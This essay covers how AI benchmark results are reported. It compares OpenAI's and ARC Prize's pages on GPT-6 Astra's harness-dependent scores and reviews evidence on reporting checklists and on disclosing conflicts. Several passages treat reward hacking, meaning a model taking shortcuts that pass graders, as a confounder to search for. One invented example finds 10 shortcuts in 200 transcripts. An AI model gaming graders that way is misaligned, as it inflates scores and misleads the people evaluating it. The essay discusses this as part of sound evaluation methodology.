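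In the Standard harness, more reasoning effort usually improved Astra's scores a great deal, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the Provider Adapter, effort made hardly any difference, so a reader who saw only those scores might conclude that Astra does not need to reason much to solve these games. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

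### What each page tells the reader

OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its second paragraph and again in a table. A footnote adds that OpenAI's harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". It does not name the settings or mention the 62.7%.

| Detail | OpenAI's release page | ARC Prize's page |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the developer's preferred harness | 99.9% | 99.9% |
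| Score in the shared harness | Absent | 62.7% |
| Difference between the harnesses | "Two settings" | Preserved reasoning and compaction |
| Reasoning effort | Highest score at any effort | A score for each of six levels |
| Cost of the runs | Absent | Given for all 12 runs |
| Margin of error | Absent | Absent |

The most misleading part of OpenAI's table is the comparison with its previous model. GPT-5.6 Sol appears beside Astra with 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. Splitting the apparent lead in the same way as the invented example in the first section gives

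99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2 = 92.1

Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points when both use the Standard harness. The remaining 37.2 points of its lead in the table come from giving Astra the other harness. Astra is clearly the better model on this test, but its lead in the table is about two thirds larger than its lead in the Standard harness.

OpenAI knew that the harness had held Sol back. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, an earlier post by Bigio and Sanders, named both settings and recommended comparing models with them switched on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the company's claim that, with these settings, Sol outperformed Claude Opus 5. Yet the release table lists Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%, so a reader would infer the opposite ranking.

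OpenAI still has a good argument for using its own harness. Bigio and Sanders point out that its products retain reasoning and use compaction, so a test without these features underestimates what customers get. ARC Prize accepts that measuring this is a separate question from how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and now reports both results. The 99.9% is therefore a reasonable score for Astra as a system, but it isn't comparable with scores from other harnesses.

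The same caution applies to claims about which developer is ahead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. A model can clear a level and still use many moves, so the result may not match Astra's, but it suggests that older models can also do very well with enough help.

The footnote did not prevent confusion. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gave both of Astra's scores, but he had to take the 62.7% from ARC Prize's page because OpenAI's page did not include it.

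In addition to its page, ARC Prize has a testing policy that links to open-source test software and to a configuration for each model, which lists the reasoning levels and token limits. For public tasks, ARC Prize also publishes the model's outputs, time taken, cost and score on each task. Readers can use these records when statements conflict. For example, when François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, gave Astra's lower score as 66% in a post, readers could check the figure against the published table.

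Outsiders cannot fully verify either headline score. Both come from the Semi-Private set of games, which ARC Prize withholds so that developers can't train on them. ARC Prize itself cannot see the hidden reasoning that its Provider Adapter passes between requests. Neither page reports a search for reward hacking or contamination in the two headline runs, although ARC Prize did study replays of Astra's play.

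This case favours structured records, but the two reports differed in more than format. OpenAI was selling a model, while ARC Prize was explaining its own benchmark and had only one test to cover. ARC Prize could have given both scores in one sentence of prose, and a structured record from OpenAI could still have included only the 99.9%. The publishers' incentives may explain more of the difference than the format does.

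### Uneven detail within one release page

OpenAI's release page has results for several dozen other tests, and the amount of detail differs greatly between them. These four all involve agents.

| Benchmark | Astra's score | Conditions on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | None specific to this test |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | Dated version, offline tasks, partial credit, official settings for Claude |
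| ExploitGym | 42.4% | Safeguards off, usual six-hour limit removed |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 39.0% | 20 recent flaws, 300-turn limit, possible unsolvable items |

The last entry is the best documented. Because older software flaws may have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from flaws disclosed in the previous three months. It warns that some of these flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be out of reach. It also reports that Sol scored 5.5% with the limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Readers can therefore see that the limit explains part of Astra's lead, but that most of the lead would probably remain without it.

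OpenAI states that removing the time limit on ExploitGym had little effect because its models are fast, but it gives no figure and doesn't say on the page whether Anthropic's models had the same extra time. It discloses that the scores listed for Claude Fable come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards, so refusals are a less likely explanation for Claude's lower score.

The page gives less detail on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on the other three tests. It does not name either model's harness or give the number of attempts. Astra scored 57.9%, 2.1 points above Claude Fable 5.1's 55.8%. A difference in harness could easily account for a lead that small, so the disclosure is not enough to show that Astra is the better model. According to a general note, every score is the highest at any effort level, which slightly favours a model with more levels.

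The longer system card does not necessarily fill such gaps. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked up OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark in Astra's system card and found "barely any details about the evaluation" and no number of test items. Both worked on Evaluation Cards, so they have a stake in better reporting, but anyone with the system card can check whether it gives the number of items.

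Readers need to know the number of test items to judge whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, a gap of 8 points. If the test had 50 items and the two samples were independent, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be about 10.6 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. With 1,000 items, the margin would be about 2.4 points and the improvement would be clear.

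A web page can also change after people have cited it. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of the release page and found that OpenAI had altered five metrics. OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run.

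Some of the edits may have been honest corrections, and two of them raised scores for Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies training and test data, told Fortune that results often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A dated list of changes at the foot of the page would be enough to let readers tell a corrected error from a new run under different conditions.

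## Whether required checklists improve what authors report

An obvious response to these gaps is to require authors to complete a checklist of everything they should disclose. Supporters of long checklists assume that this makes reports more complete and tests better. There is little evidence on this from AI, but medical journals have used such checklists since the 1990s, and several groups have tested them in randomised trials.

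### Journals that endorse CONSORT

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reports of randomized clinical trials. One item covers allocation concealment, meaning how the researchers hid upcoming treatment assignments from the staff who enrolled patients. If a doctor knows that the next patient enrolled will get a placebo, she may hold back someone she is worried about, which would bias the comparison.

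Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Reporting was better in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were significant at the 1% level. For allocation concealment, the relative risk was 1.81, with a 99% interval from 1.25 to 2.61. The relative risk here is

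RR = (share of trials reporting the item in endorsing journals) / (share in other journals)

*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) cites a sample of 616 trials from 2006 in which only 25% reported how they concealed allocation. If that were the share in journals that did not endorse CONSORT, a relative risk of 1.81 would imply about 45% in journals that did. This would be a large improvement, but most trials would still not report how they concealed allocation.

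None of the 50 evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, so the endorsing journals may also have had stricter editors or better-trained authors, which would confound the comparison. Some evaluations compared the same journals before and after endorsement, but reporting may have been improving everywhere. Turner and colleagues rated the validity of many evaluations as low or unclear. Three members of their team lead the CONSORT Group. They counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT whether it required a completed checklist or merely recommended the guideline, so their result is weak evidence about required checklists. A similar review of nine other reporting guidelines was inconclusive, according to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*.

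### A required checklist that nobody verified

In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested a checklist for ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal research, at the journal PLOS ONE. Between March and June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to normal handling or to a group whose authors were asked to complete the checklist and give the page number for each item. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment. Trained assessors then scored the 672 accepted papers without knowing which group each belonged to.

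No paper in either group met all 38 items. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items without the request and 39.5% with it, a gain of about one item. After correction for the number of comparisons, only one item clearly improved. The share of papers describing the animals' living conditions, such as food, light and temperature, rose from 52% to 74%.

The trial does not rule out a small benefit on individual items. The checklist group did better on 29 of the 38 items and worse on only six. In an unplanned analysis, the share of papers stating whether animals were assigned at random rose from 29.1% to 41.5%. The trial was large enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item, but it could easily have missed smaller effects.

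The trial is much stronger evidence than the comparison of journals because it used random assignment and blinded scoring, but it tested a weak version of a required checklist. PLOS ONE told authors that they had to complete the checklist but let manuscripts proceed without one after a second request, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in that group never had one. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

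### Why observational and randomised results differ

Nature's journals had much better results. Since May 2013, they have required authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist while revising a manuscript. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change, along with similar papers from other journals. It counted animal studies that reported four key items: randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals. At Nature's journals, the number rose from 0 of 203 studies to 31 of 181. At the other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after. Subtracting the change at the other journals gives

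(31/181 − 0/203) − (1/189 − 1/164) ≈ 17 percentage points

At PLOS ONE, by contrast, 1.5% of papers in the control group and 0.9% in the checklist group reported the same four items.

The subtraction removes trends common to all the journals, but not the effect of anything else that changed at Nature's journals in 2013. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, which scored papers automatically, describes "a significant push with authors" at *Nature* in 2013 and 2014. Hair and colleagues also point out that Nature's editors were heavily involved, whereas editors in their own trial were not involved after the request. The two results may therefore both be correct, each for a different policy. Nature's authors also had a strong incentive to cooperate, since they completed the checklist when they were close to publishing in a prestigious journal.

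Even the 17-point gain at Nature's journals is evidence only that the policy made reports more complete, not that it made experiments better. A paper could meet the blinding item by stating that the assessors were *not* blinded, so an author could comply without changing the experiment.

### Better lists and expert checks

CONSORT has extensions for particular kinds of trial, which authors may struggle to combine. Hopewell and colleagues tested whether a single list tailored to each trial would improve reporting. Authors revising manuscripts at 46 journals used a website that gave half of them such a list. In the 197 reports analysed, authors with the tailored list reported 51% of the important items and the others reported 47% (95% interval for the difference, −2 to 10 points). More than a fifth of the authors had chosen the wrong extensions or missed the right ones, so some of the tailored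 lists did not fit the trial.

Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave authors the checklist earlier, as part of a template to use while writing. Authors with the template fully reported 57% of items, compared with 50% for authors who were only advised which guideline to use. But only 37 of the 130 participants returned a manuscript, and the interval for the difference, −5 to 18 points, included zero. An earlier trial, in which students wrote in a controlled session, found a benefit from a writing aid, so templates may improve reporting when people use them.

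Checklists improved reporting most clearly when someone checked authors' answers against the manuscript. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 24 manuscripts at BMJ Open. All the authors had already submitted a CONSORT checklist, yet their manuscripts adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of eight core items. For a randomly chosen half of the manuscripts, a doctoral student with expertise in CONSORT compared the text with the checklist and sent the authors specific requests. After revision, these manuscripts averaged 7.0 items and the other half averaged 5.7. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58).

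The journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts, so they had no revised version to score. The researchers gave each an assumed score of 8 − b, where b was its score at submission. This rule gives the highest scores to the manuscripts that scored lowest at submission, on the reasoning that rejecting a poorly reported trial is also a success for the journal. The result does not depend on this odd assumption, since the difference among the 18 revised manuscripts was larger, at 1.75 items. However, the result comes from one small trial, in which one person made all the checks.

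| Trial | What authors received | Manuscripts in analysis | Items reported without it | Items reported with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Request for a checklist | 672 | 36.8% (median) | 39.5% (median) |
| Hopewell and colleagues | Tailored checklist | 197 | 47% | 51% |
| Struthers and colleagues | Writing template | 37 | 50% | 57% |
| Blanco and colleagues (2020) | Expert check of a submitted checklist | 24 | 71% | 88% |

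The trials used different lists, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. A list or template alone may well add a few points, but none of these trials showed a clear overall gain without an expert check. Involving a second person is not always enough either. Blanco and colleagues report that an earlier trial found no benefit from suggesting that peer reviewers use reporting guidelines, and that another found a smaller effect than expected from adding a statistician's review.

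Authors' checklist answers can also be wrong when nobody checks them. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually*, compared 12 published trials with their checklists. Six trials needed a CONSORT extension, which none of their authors had used. Of the other six checklists, only one matched its paper on every item examined. One trial's authors claimed to have reported allocation concealment, but their paper said only that someone had picked a card blindly for each participant. Twelve papers are too few to show how common such errors are. The journals had published these checklists, so anyone could have found the mismatches.

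### What a list can change

A checklist should help most with facts that an author knows but forgot to write down. The item that improved at PLOS ONE fits this, because any laboratory knows what it fed its mice and can add a sentence about it in minutes. An AI developer could just as easily add a token limit or harness version.

A list can also make omissions visible, since a blank beside "number of attempts" is easier to notice than a missing sentence in a 200-page system card. If evaluators adopt the list before testing, it can limit selective reporting too. For example, if the list includes an item for the score in every harness they tried, an evaluator who wants to publish only the best score would have to leave that item blank or give a false answer.

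These benefits are small if authors treat the list as paperwork. In a pilot study, *GoodReports* compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors completed a checklist. Fifteen gained no information on the checklist's methods items. Most of those fifteen were still missing some of these items, so their authors had more to report.

Most of the checklists in these studies reached authors after the research was over, when even a conscientious author could admit that nobody had calculated the sample size but couldn't change it. Similarly, an evaluator who has deleted the transcripts can't search them for reward hacking. A checklist might improve tests if evaluators used it while planning them, but these trials measured only reporting.

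Checking also takes time. The BMJ Open check covered eight items and took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. PLOS ONE was publishing about 5,000 animal studies a year, so a similar check there would have taken about 7,250 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs. AI developers publish far fewer reports. At 87 minutes per test, checking a system card with 40 tests would take 58 hours, which is probably little work compared with running the tests.

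### Checklists in machine learning and procurement

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 under Joelle Pineau. Authors used it to report whether their papers gave details such as the number of runs and the range of settings tried. The conference also encouraged authors to release their code and organised a challenge to reproduce accepted papers. Because these three changes came together, a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the checklist's effect. Authors also filled in the checklist themselves, so their answers need to be checked against their papers, as researchers did for CONSORT.

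Government procurement is a closer parallel to company reports. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. The form is nominally voluntary, but in practice vendors have to submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials.

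Vendors described the intended uses of their products much better than their data or tests. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score for intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest score for training data. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a figure. One vendor wrote that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". An answer like this leaves no blank on the form, and the coalition's reviews focus mainly on completeness.

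The interviews help explain these answers. People on both sides wanted the same form to advertise a product, support due diligence and start a conversation. These purposes conflict because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry that works as a marketplace. An official doing due diligence would want to know where a product fails, but a vendor advertising it has little reason to disclose that. When asked about performance, one vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which doesn't measure the accuracy of the reports.

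Vendors also worried that competitors would read their answers, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Other vendors had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. Requiring these vendors to answer could not have produced that information unless the other company also had to answer.

The forms worked better for starting a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", and an official could then ask what the reviewers do. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using FactSheets this way, alongside audits and pilot projects, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. Their study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether vendors disclosed more than they would have without the forms.

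### Required or optional fields

Reuel and colleagues argue against asking evaluators to complete another form. In their view, checklists take a lot of effort and repeat work developers already do for model and system cards, and such documentation has seen little uptake. Their reporting framework, Evaluation Cards, therefore fills its fields mostly from existing sources and allows blanks, because even a partial record gives readers something to compare. It omits items that rarely appear in published documents, such as pilot runs, and leaves those to other mechanisms like preregistration.

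The main objection to optional fields is that they stay empty, as the scan described earlier suggests. Software can also gather only what someone has already published, so a permissive format gives developers little reason to reveal unflattering details. For example, a developer could have a full record in Evaluation Cards without mentioning the prompts it tried and discarded in pilot runs.

Making a field compulsory does not ensure a useful answer. An evaluator could satisfy a rule against blanks by writing "Proprietary methods", whereas a blank would at least make it clear that the information is missing. Compulsory fields work best for facts that software can export from a run record, such as the token limit, the harness version and the number of attempts, because reporting them takes almost no effort and a program can check them against the log. The findings of a search for reward hacking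 take more work to report and verify, so requiring them is worthwhile only if someone will read the answers.

A short compulsory core with optional fields therefore seems better than either extreme. Based on the ARRIVE trial, Hair and colleagues similarly suggest that reformers start with the few items that matter most. But the evidence for short lists is indirect, because none of these trials compared a short list with a long one.

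### Reports that no editor can refuse

A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until the author supplies a missing detail, but an AI developer publishes its own system card, and usually nobody can stop it. The PLOS ONE trial is the closest match, because nobody verified the checklists or insisted on them. It suggests that a checklist alone would do little to improve company reports.

The effect on companies could be even smaller. Most scientists have no reason to hide details such as what their mice ate, but a developer may leave out a description of its harness because the harness is a trade secret or inflates the score. Reminders do not prevent deliberate omissions. But developers can fill in many fields automatically from their logs, and a major model release attracts far more scrutiny than a typical animal study. These advantages might make a checklist more effective for AI than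 it was at PLOS ONE, though they matter most for routine settings.

The better results from Nature's journals and BMJ Open are relevant where someone can withhold something the developer wants, as when a leaderboard operator can reject an entry or a government buyer can delay a contract. Either could follow the BMJ Open procedure by comparing the form with the run records, sending specific requests and waiting for answers before going ahead. A leaderboard operator could also test whether this works by checking a random half of submissions and comparing their final reports with those of the other half. The BMJ Open trial detected an effect with only 24 manuscripts, so the operator might have an answer within a year.

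## Whether long lists of confounders give readers false assurance

Suppose a developer completed every item on a long checklist, and its report named twenty confounders. This looks like an improvement on a report that names three. But some of the extra trust that readers place in the score may be unearned, for these reasons:

- The list includes only the confounders that its author knows about.
- Naming a confounder does not remove it or measure it.
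- Readers take a long list as a sign of careful testing.
- The few items that matter get lost among the many that don't.
- Authors who have disclosed a problem feel free to claim more.

A reader who remembers that lists of confounders are incomplete, and that naming a confounder does not measure its effect, would not be misled by either fact. The argument that long lists give false assurance therefore depends on how readers and authors behave. Most of the evidence on their behavior comes from medicine and from experiments on conflicts of interest.

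### What one author's list leaves out

Even researchers who study the same question for decades do not agree on its confounders. *Evaluation of confounding in epidemiologic studies assessing alcohol consumption* (Wallach, Serghiou and colleagues, 2020) examined 87 studies of drinking and ischemic heart disease. In 85 of them, researchers tried to account for confounders, using a median of nine variables. Wallach and colleagues sorted the variables into 88 categories, such as smoking, age and education. No two studies covered the same set of categories, and 33 categories appeared in only one study.

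Some of this variation is reasonable, since a study of women doesn't need to adjust for sex. Other gaps are harder to defend. Only three studies included drinking history, even though earlier research had suggested that drinking patterns matter.

Two studies could also name the same confounder and treat it differently. Of the 68 studies that sorted people into smoking categories, only 20 used the simple division into never, former and current smokers. Two AI reports that both list "contamination" may likewise be based on very different checks, or on none.

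Some confounders are missing from a list because nobody knows about them yet, like the internet access that Anthropic discovered months after its cyber tests. Adjusting for the known ones may not be enough either. The Catalog of Bias, a public reference on errors in health research, describes a study that found less cancer among people taking the diabetes drug metformin, even after statistical adjustment. Randomised trials so far show no convincing effect on cancer.

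The best reply to this concern is that other people can add to a published list. Wallach and colleagues could identify what each study of alcohol and heart disease had missed only because each study listed its variables. The combined list of 88 kinds of confounder would be a useful starting point for anyone planning the next one. But few readers would want all 88 in every paper, so a combined list works better as a shared reference for researchers than as a section of each report.

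### Naming a confounder seldom changes the conclusion

A list would do more good if it led authors to moderate their claims. *Interpretation of epidemiologic studies very often lacked adequate consideration of confounding* (Hemkens, Ewald and colleagues, 2017) checked whether authors had done so in 120 randomly chosen observational studies from leading journals. Wallach and colleagues later used the same questions to assess their 87 studies.

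| | Hemkens and colleagues | Wallach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned or alluded to confounding | 73% | 85% |
| Said it possibly or likely affected the findings | 24% | 33% |
| Asked readers for caution because of it | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| Included limitations from confounding or other bias in the conclusions | 3.3% | 10.3% |

In Hemkens and colleagues' sample, 88 studies mentioned or alluded to confounding, and two of them included a call for caution. The pattern may be improving, but the 13 alcohol studies published since 2010 are too few to be sure. Twelve of them explicitly mentioned confounding and two included a call for caution. Of the 74 older alcohol studies, 44 explicitly mentioned confounding and three included a call for caution.

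Neither review checked whether the confident conclusions were wrong. A team that measured the important confounders well may have been right to be confident. The reviews also did not compare authors who listed many confounders with authors who listed few. They are good evidence that authors can name a confounder and then ignore it, but they don't show that naming it made authors more confident.

A long list of confounders can also make a solid result look doubtful. The Catalog of Bias notes that a very large effect, such as that of general anaesthesia, can outweigh all the plausible confounders combined. Similarly, few of the confounders measured so far could account for GPT-6 Astra's 55-point lead over its predecessor in a shared harness.

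In medicine, Hemkens and colleagues found that studies whose authors thought confounding possibly or likely affected the findings received a median of 6.3 citations a year, compared with 4.0 for studies whose authors thought it unlikely. This comparison is itself observational, and perhaps more careful teams also do more interesting work. Still, it doesn't support the worry developers might have that admitting a weakness will reduce the attention they get.

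### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) is the best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire. In the experiment, advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and listeners did not discount that advice enough. Cain's doctoral dissertation reports the experiment in full.

The 147 participants were students who acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and then guessed its value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For advisers with this conflict of interest, half the sheets giving their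 suggestions carried a warning about it in large bold type and half did not mention it.

| Average per jar | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own best guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
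| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The estimator's guess equals the suggestion minus whatever the estimator takes off. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00 and the average amount taken off by $2.67, so

change in guess = 4.00 − 2.67 = $1.33

Estimators therefore removed only about two thirds of the extra exaggeration. Their errors increased significantly, but the increases in their guesses and in their discounting were not statistically significant. The fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

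*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two possible reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect (strategic exaggeration), and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing). An AI developer could likewise feel less guilty about a bold headline if the caveats appear late in a long report.

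A weakness of the coin experiment is that participants tended to undervalue the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses varied widely.

Cain describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. The 261 participants either advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses, which averaged about $190,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 on average when it was not disclosed and $255,394 when it was. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice significantly, which helped their accuracy, but Cain reports that disclosure affected payoffs much as it had with the coins. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which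 advisers had reputations to protect, and also conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

Disclosure helped in other experiments. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews several of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build reputations, and Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. For example, advisers often knew a narrow range for the true value and gave advice outside it.

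Cain is defending his own earlier work, but his objection helps explain when disclosure should work. Advisers behave better if others can catch them exaggerating. A developer that publishes its transcripts can be caught this way, while one that publishes only a paragraph of caveats can plausibly deny having misled anyone.

None of these experiments tested a list of confounders. The advisers disclosed a motive in one line, and estimators had no way to calculate how much to discount the advice. Readers of an evaluation report could correct for a confounder much more easily if the report gave the number of points it added to the score. The experiments are therefore most relevant to lists of confounders whose effects haven't been measured.

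*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, describes disclosure as the one thing that very different policies on conflicts of interest have in common. Cain and Banker consider perhaps the most consequential harm of disclosure to be that people may rely on it instead of removing the conflict. Similarly, an AI evaluator could write "harnesses differed" instead of running both models in both harnesses, which might cost about $91, as it did for Zhang and colleagues.

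### Warnings and the number people remember

Readers of an AI report usually see the score before the caveats, and a number can affect people's judgement even after they learn it is unreliable. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low.

All the students also received a warning about the suggestion. Some read that it came from a person trying to push their answer up, some that it came from a person trying to push it down, and some that it was random. Others got a vague notice that its source "may have been trying" to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the kind of warning made no significant difference.

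Every group in the experiment received a warning, so the results cannot show that warnings are useless. But they suggest that telling readers the direction of an error may help them no more than vague boilerplate. An evaluator who knows that shortcuts inflated a score should therefore publish a corrected score alongside the original.

### A long list as a sign of careful work

Readers have some reason to trust authors who list many confounders, because careful testers probably notice more of them. Suppose that half of all evaluators are careful, and that 80% of careful evaluators and 40% of careless ones publish a long list. The chance that an evaluator with a long list is careful is then

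(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%

Now suppose someone publishes a template with twenty standard caveats, and 80% of careless evaluators paste it into their reports. The chance that a report with a long list comes from a careful evaluator falls from 67% to 50%, so the list no longer helps readers judge the evaluator. Readers who still assume 67% are overconfident by 17 percentage points.

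Acknowledging limitations is already common enough to be a weak signal. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems and found that 18 acknowledged limitations, usually in general terms, though eight did so comprehensively. The report on Cohere's Aya model, for example, discussed its prompting methods and how well the results could be reproduced. OpenAI's o1 system card covered limits in the tests' scope but not substantial weaknesses in the procedures. Like STREAM, Audit Cards grade only the reporting, so a high score would not show that the tests were good.

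Nobody appears to have tested whether a list of confounders changes how far people trust an AI evaluation. A simple experiment could give three groups the same score with no list, a long list or a short list with measurements. Each person would give a range they were 90% sure would contain the score from a rerun with a different harness, and the researchers would then do the rerun. If the ranges were narrower with the long list and contained the actual score less often, the list would have caused false assurance. About 150 people per group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 75% to 60% in the share of ranges that contained the actual score.

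### Important items lost among minor ones

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued against long disclosures on the grounds that people rarely read or understand the ones that laws require for loans, medical treatment and online contracts. One form may contain too much to absorb, and people receive so many forms that even a short one may get little attention.

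Suppose a report lists twenty confounders in no particular order, three of which could change its conclusion, and a reader reads only five, chosen at random. The reader has about a 40% chance of missing all three and less than a 1% chance of seeing them all. If the author puts those three at the top, anyone who reads the first five will see all three.

Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers often read evaluation reports at a high level because they lack time and technical background. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed said policymakers need clear takeaways. These interviews are evidence of what readers want, but they don't show how much readers would understand from either kind of report.

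Specialists can benefit from the same detail. Staufer and colleagues heard that auditors currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, partly to reproduce results. To find the grading error on HAL's airline test, Liu needed stored records that hardly any lay reader would open. Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote mainly about ordinary consumers, so their argument justifies keeping a long list off the front page of a report but does little to justify deleting it.

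### The cost of leaving items out

The strongest argument for long lists is that if a report does not mention reward hacking, readers can't tell whether the testers looked and found none, found some and didn't report it, or never looked. Of the 87 alcohol studies, 43 included no statement about whether confounding had affected their findings, so readers had to guess what the authors thought.

Failing to disclose conflicts of interest is also a problem. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Another part of Anthropic already worked with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. One sentence disclosing the existing relationship would have let readers of the releases weigh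 it themselves.

A list that only names confounders still leaves readers unsure whether anyone checked for them, so each item also needs a status, such as "checked, none found in 200 transcripts" or "not checked". Twenty such entries would fit on one page, and those marked "not checked" might be the most useful.

### The same score in three forms

Suppose a report publishes the 73.0% from the invented run record described earlier, and the 500 tasks are software repairs. The report's author could describe the confounders in an unranked list:

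> Results may be affected by harness choice, prompt wording, temperature, token limits, time limits, number of attempts, tool access, network access, context length, compaction, hosting, software versions, hardware, random seeds, grader errors, ambiguous tasks, contamination, reward hacking, refusals and evaluation awareness.

Readers can infer from a sentence listing twenty hazards that the author has heard of them, but not whether the score of 73.0% is too high or too low, or by how much. The same sentence would be equally true under a score of 40% from a different benchmark.

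Alternatively, the author could publish four measured items:

| Hazard | Direction | Estimated size | Check done | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Higher than in a public harness | 7 points | Reran the tasks in one public harness | Other harnesses |
| Ungraded attempts | Too low | Up to 5 points | Counted 75 ungraded attempts as failures | How many would have passed |
| Reward hacking | Too high | 3.7 points | Read 200 random successes and found 10 shortcuts | Could be 2.0 to 6.5 points, or more if reviewers missed cases |
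| Contamination | Too high | 3 points | Scored 70% on 100 new tasks | Margin of about 10 points; new tasks may be harder |

Readers can now calculate that removing the estimated shortcuts lowers the score to about 69%. Allowing for uncertainty in the shortcut estimate and for the ungraded attempts gives a range of 66.5% to 76% in this harness and on these tasks. Subtracting the contamination estimate as well could count some attempts twice, because some of the shortcuts may have occurred on contaminated tasks.

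The author's remaining option is to narrow the headline claim to what the test measured:

> Model A passed the hidden tests in 73.0% of 1,500 attempts at 500 public repair tasks, running in its developer's harness with up to 10 million tokens and one hour per attempt.

A claim that a model passed certain tests with a stated harness and budget needs little qualification, provided the grader worked as intended. Shortcuts and contamination would not make the claim false, because it is not about the model's skill.

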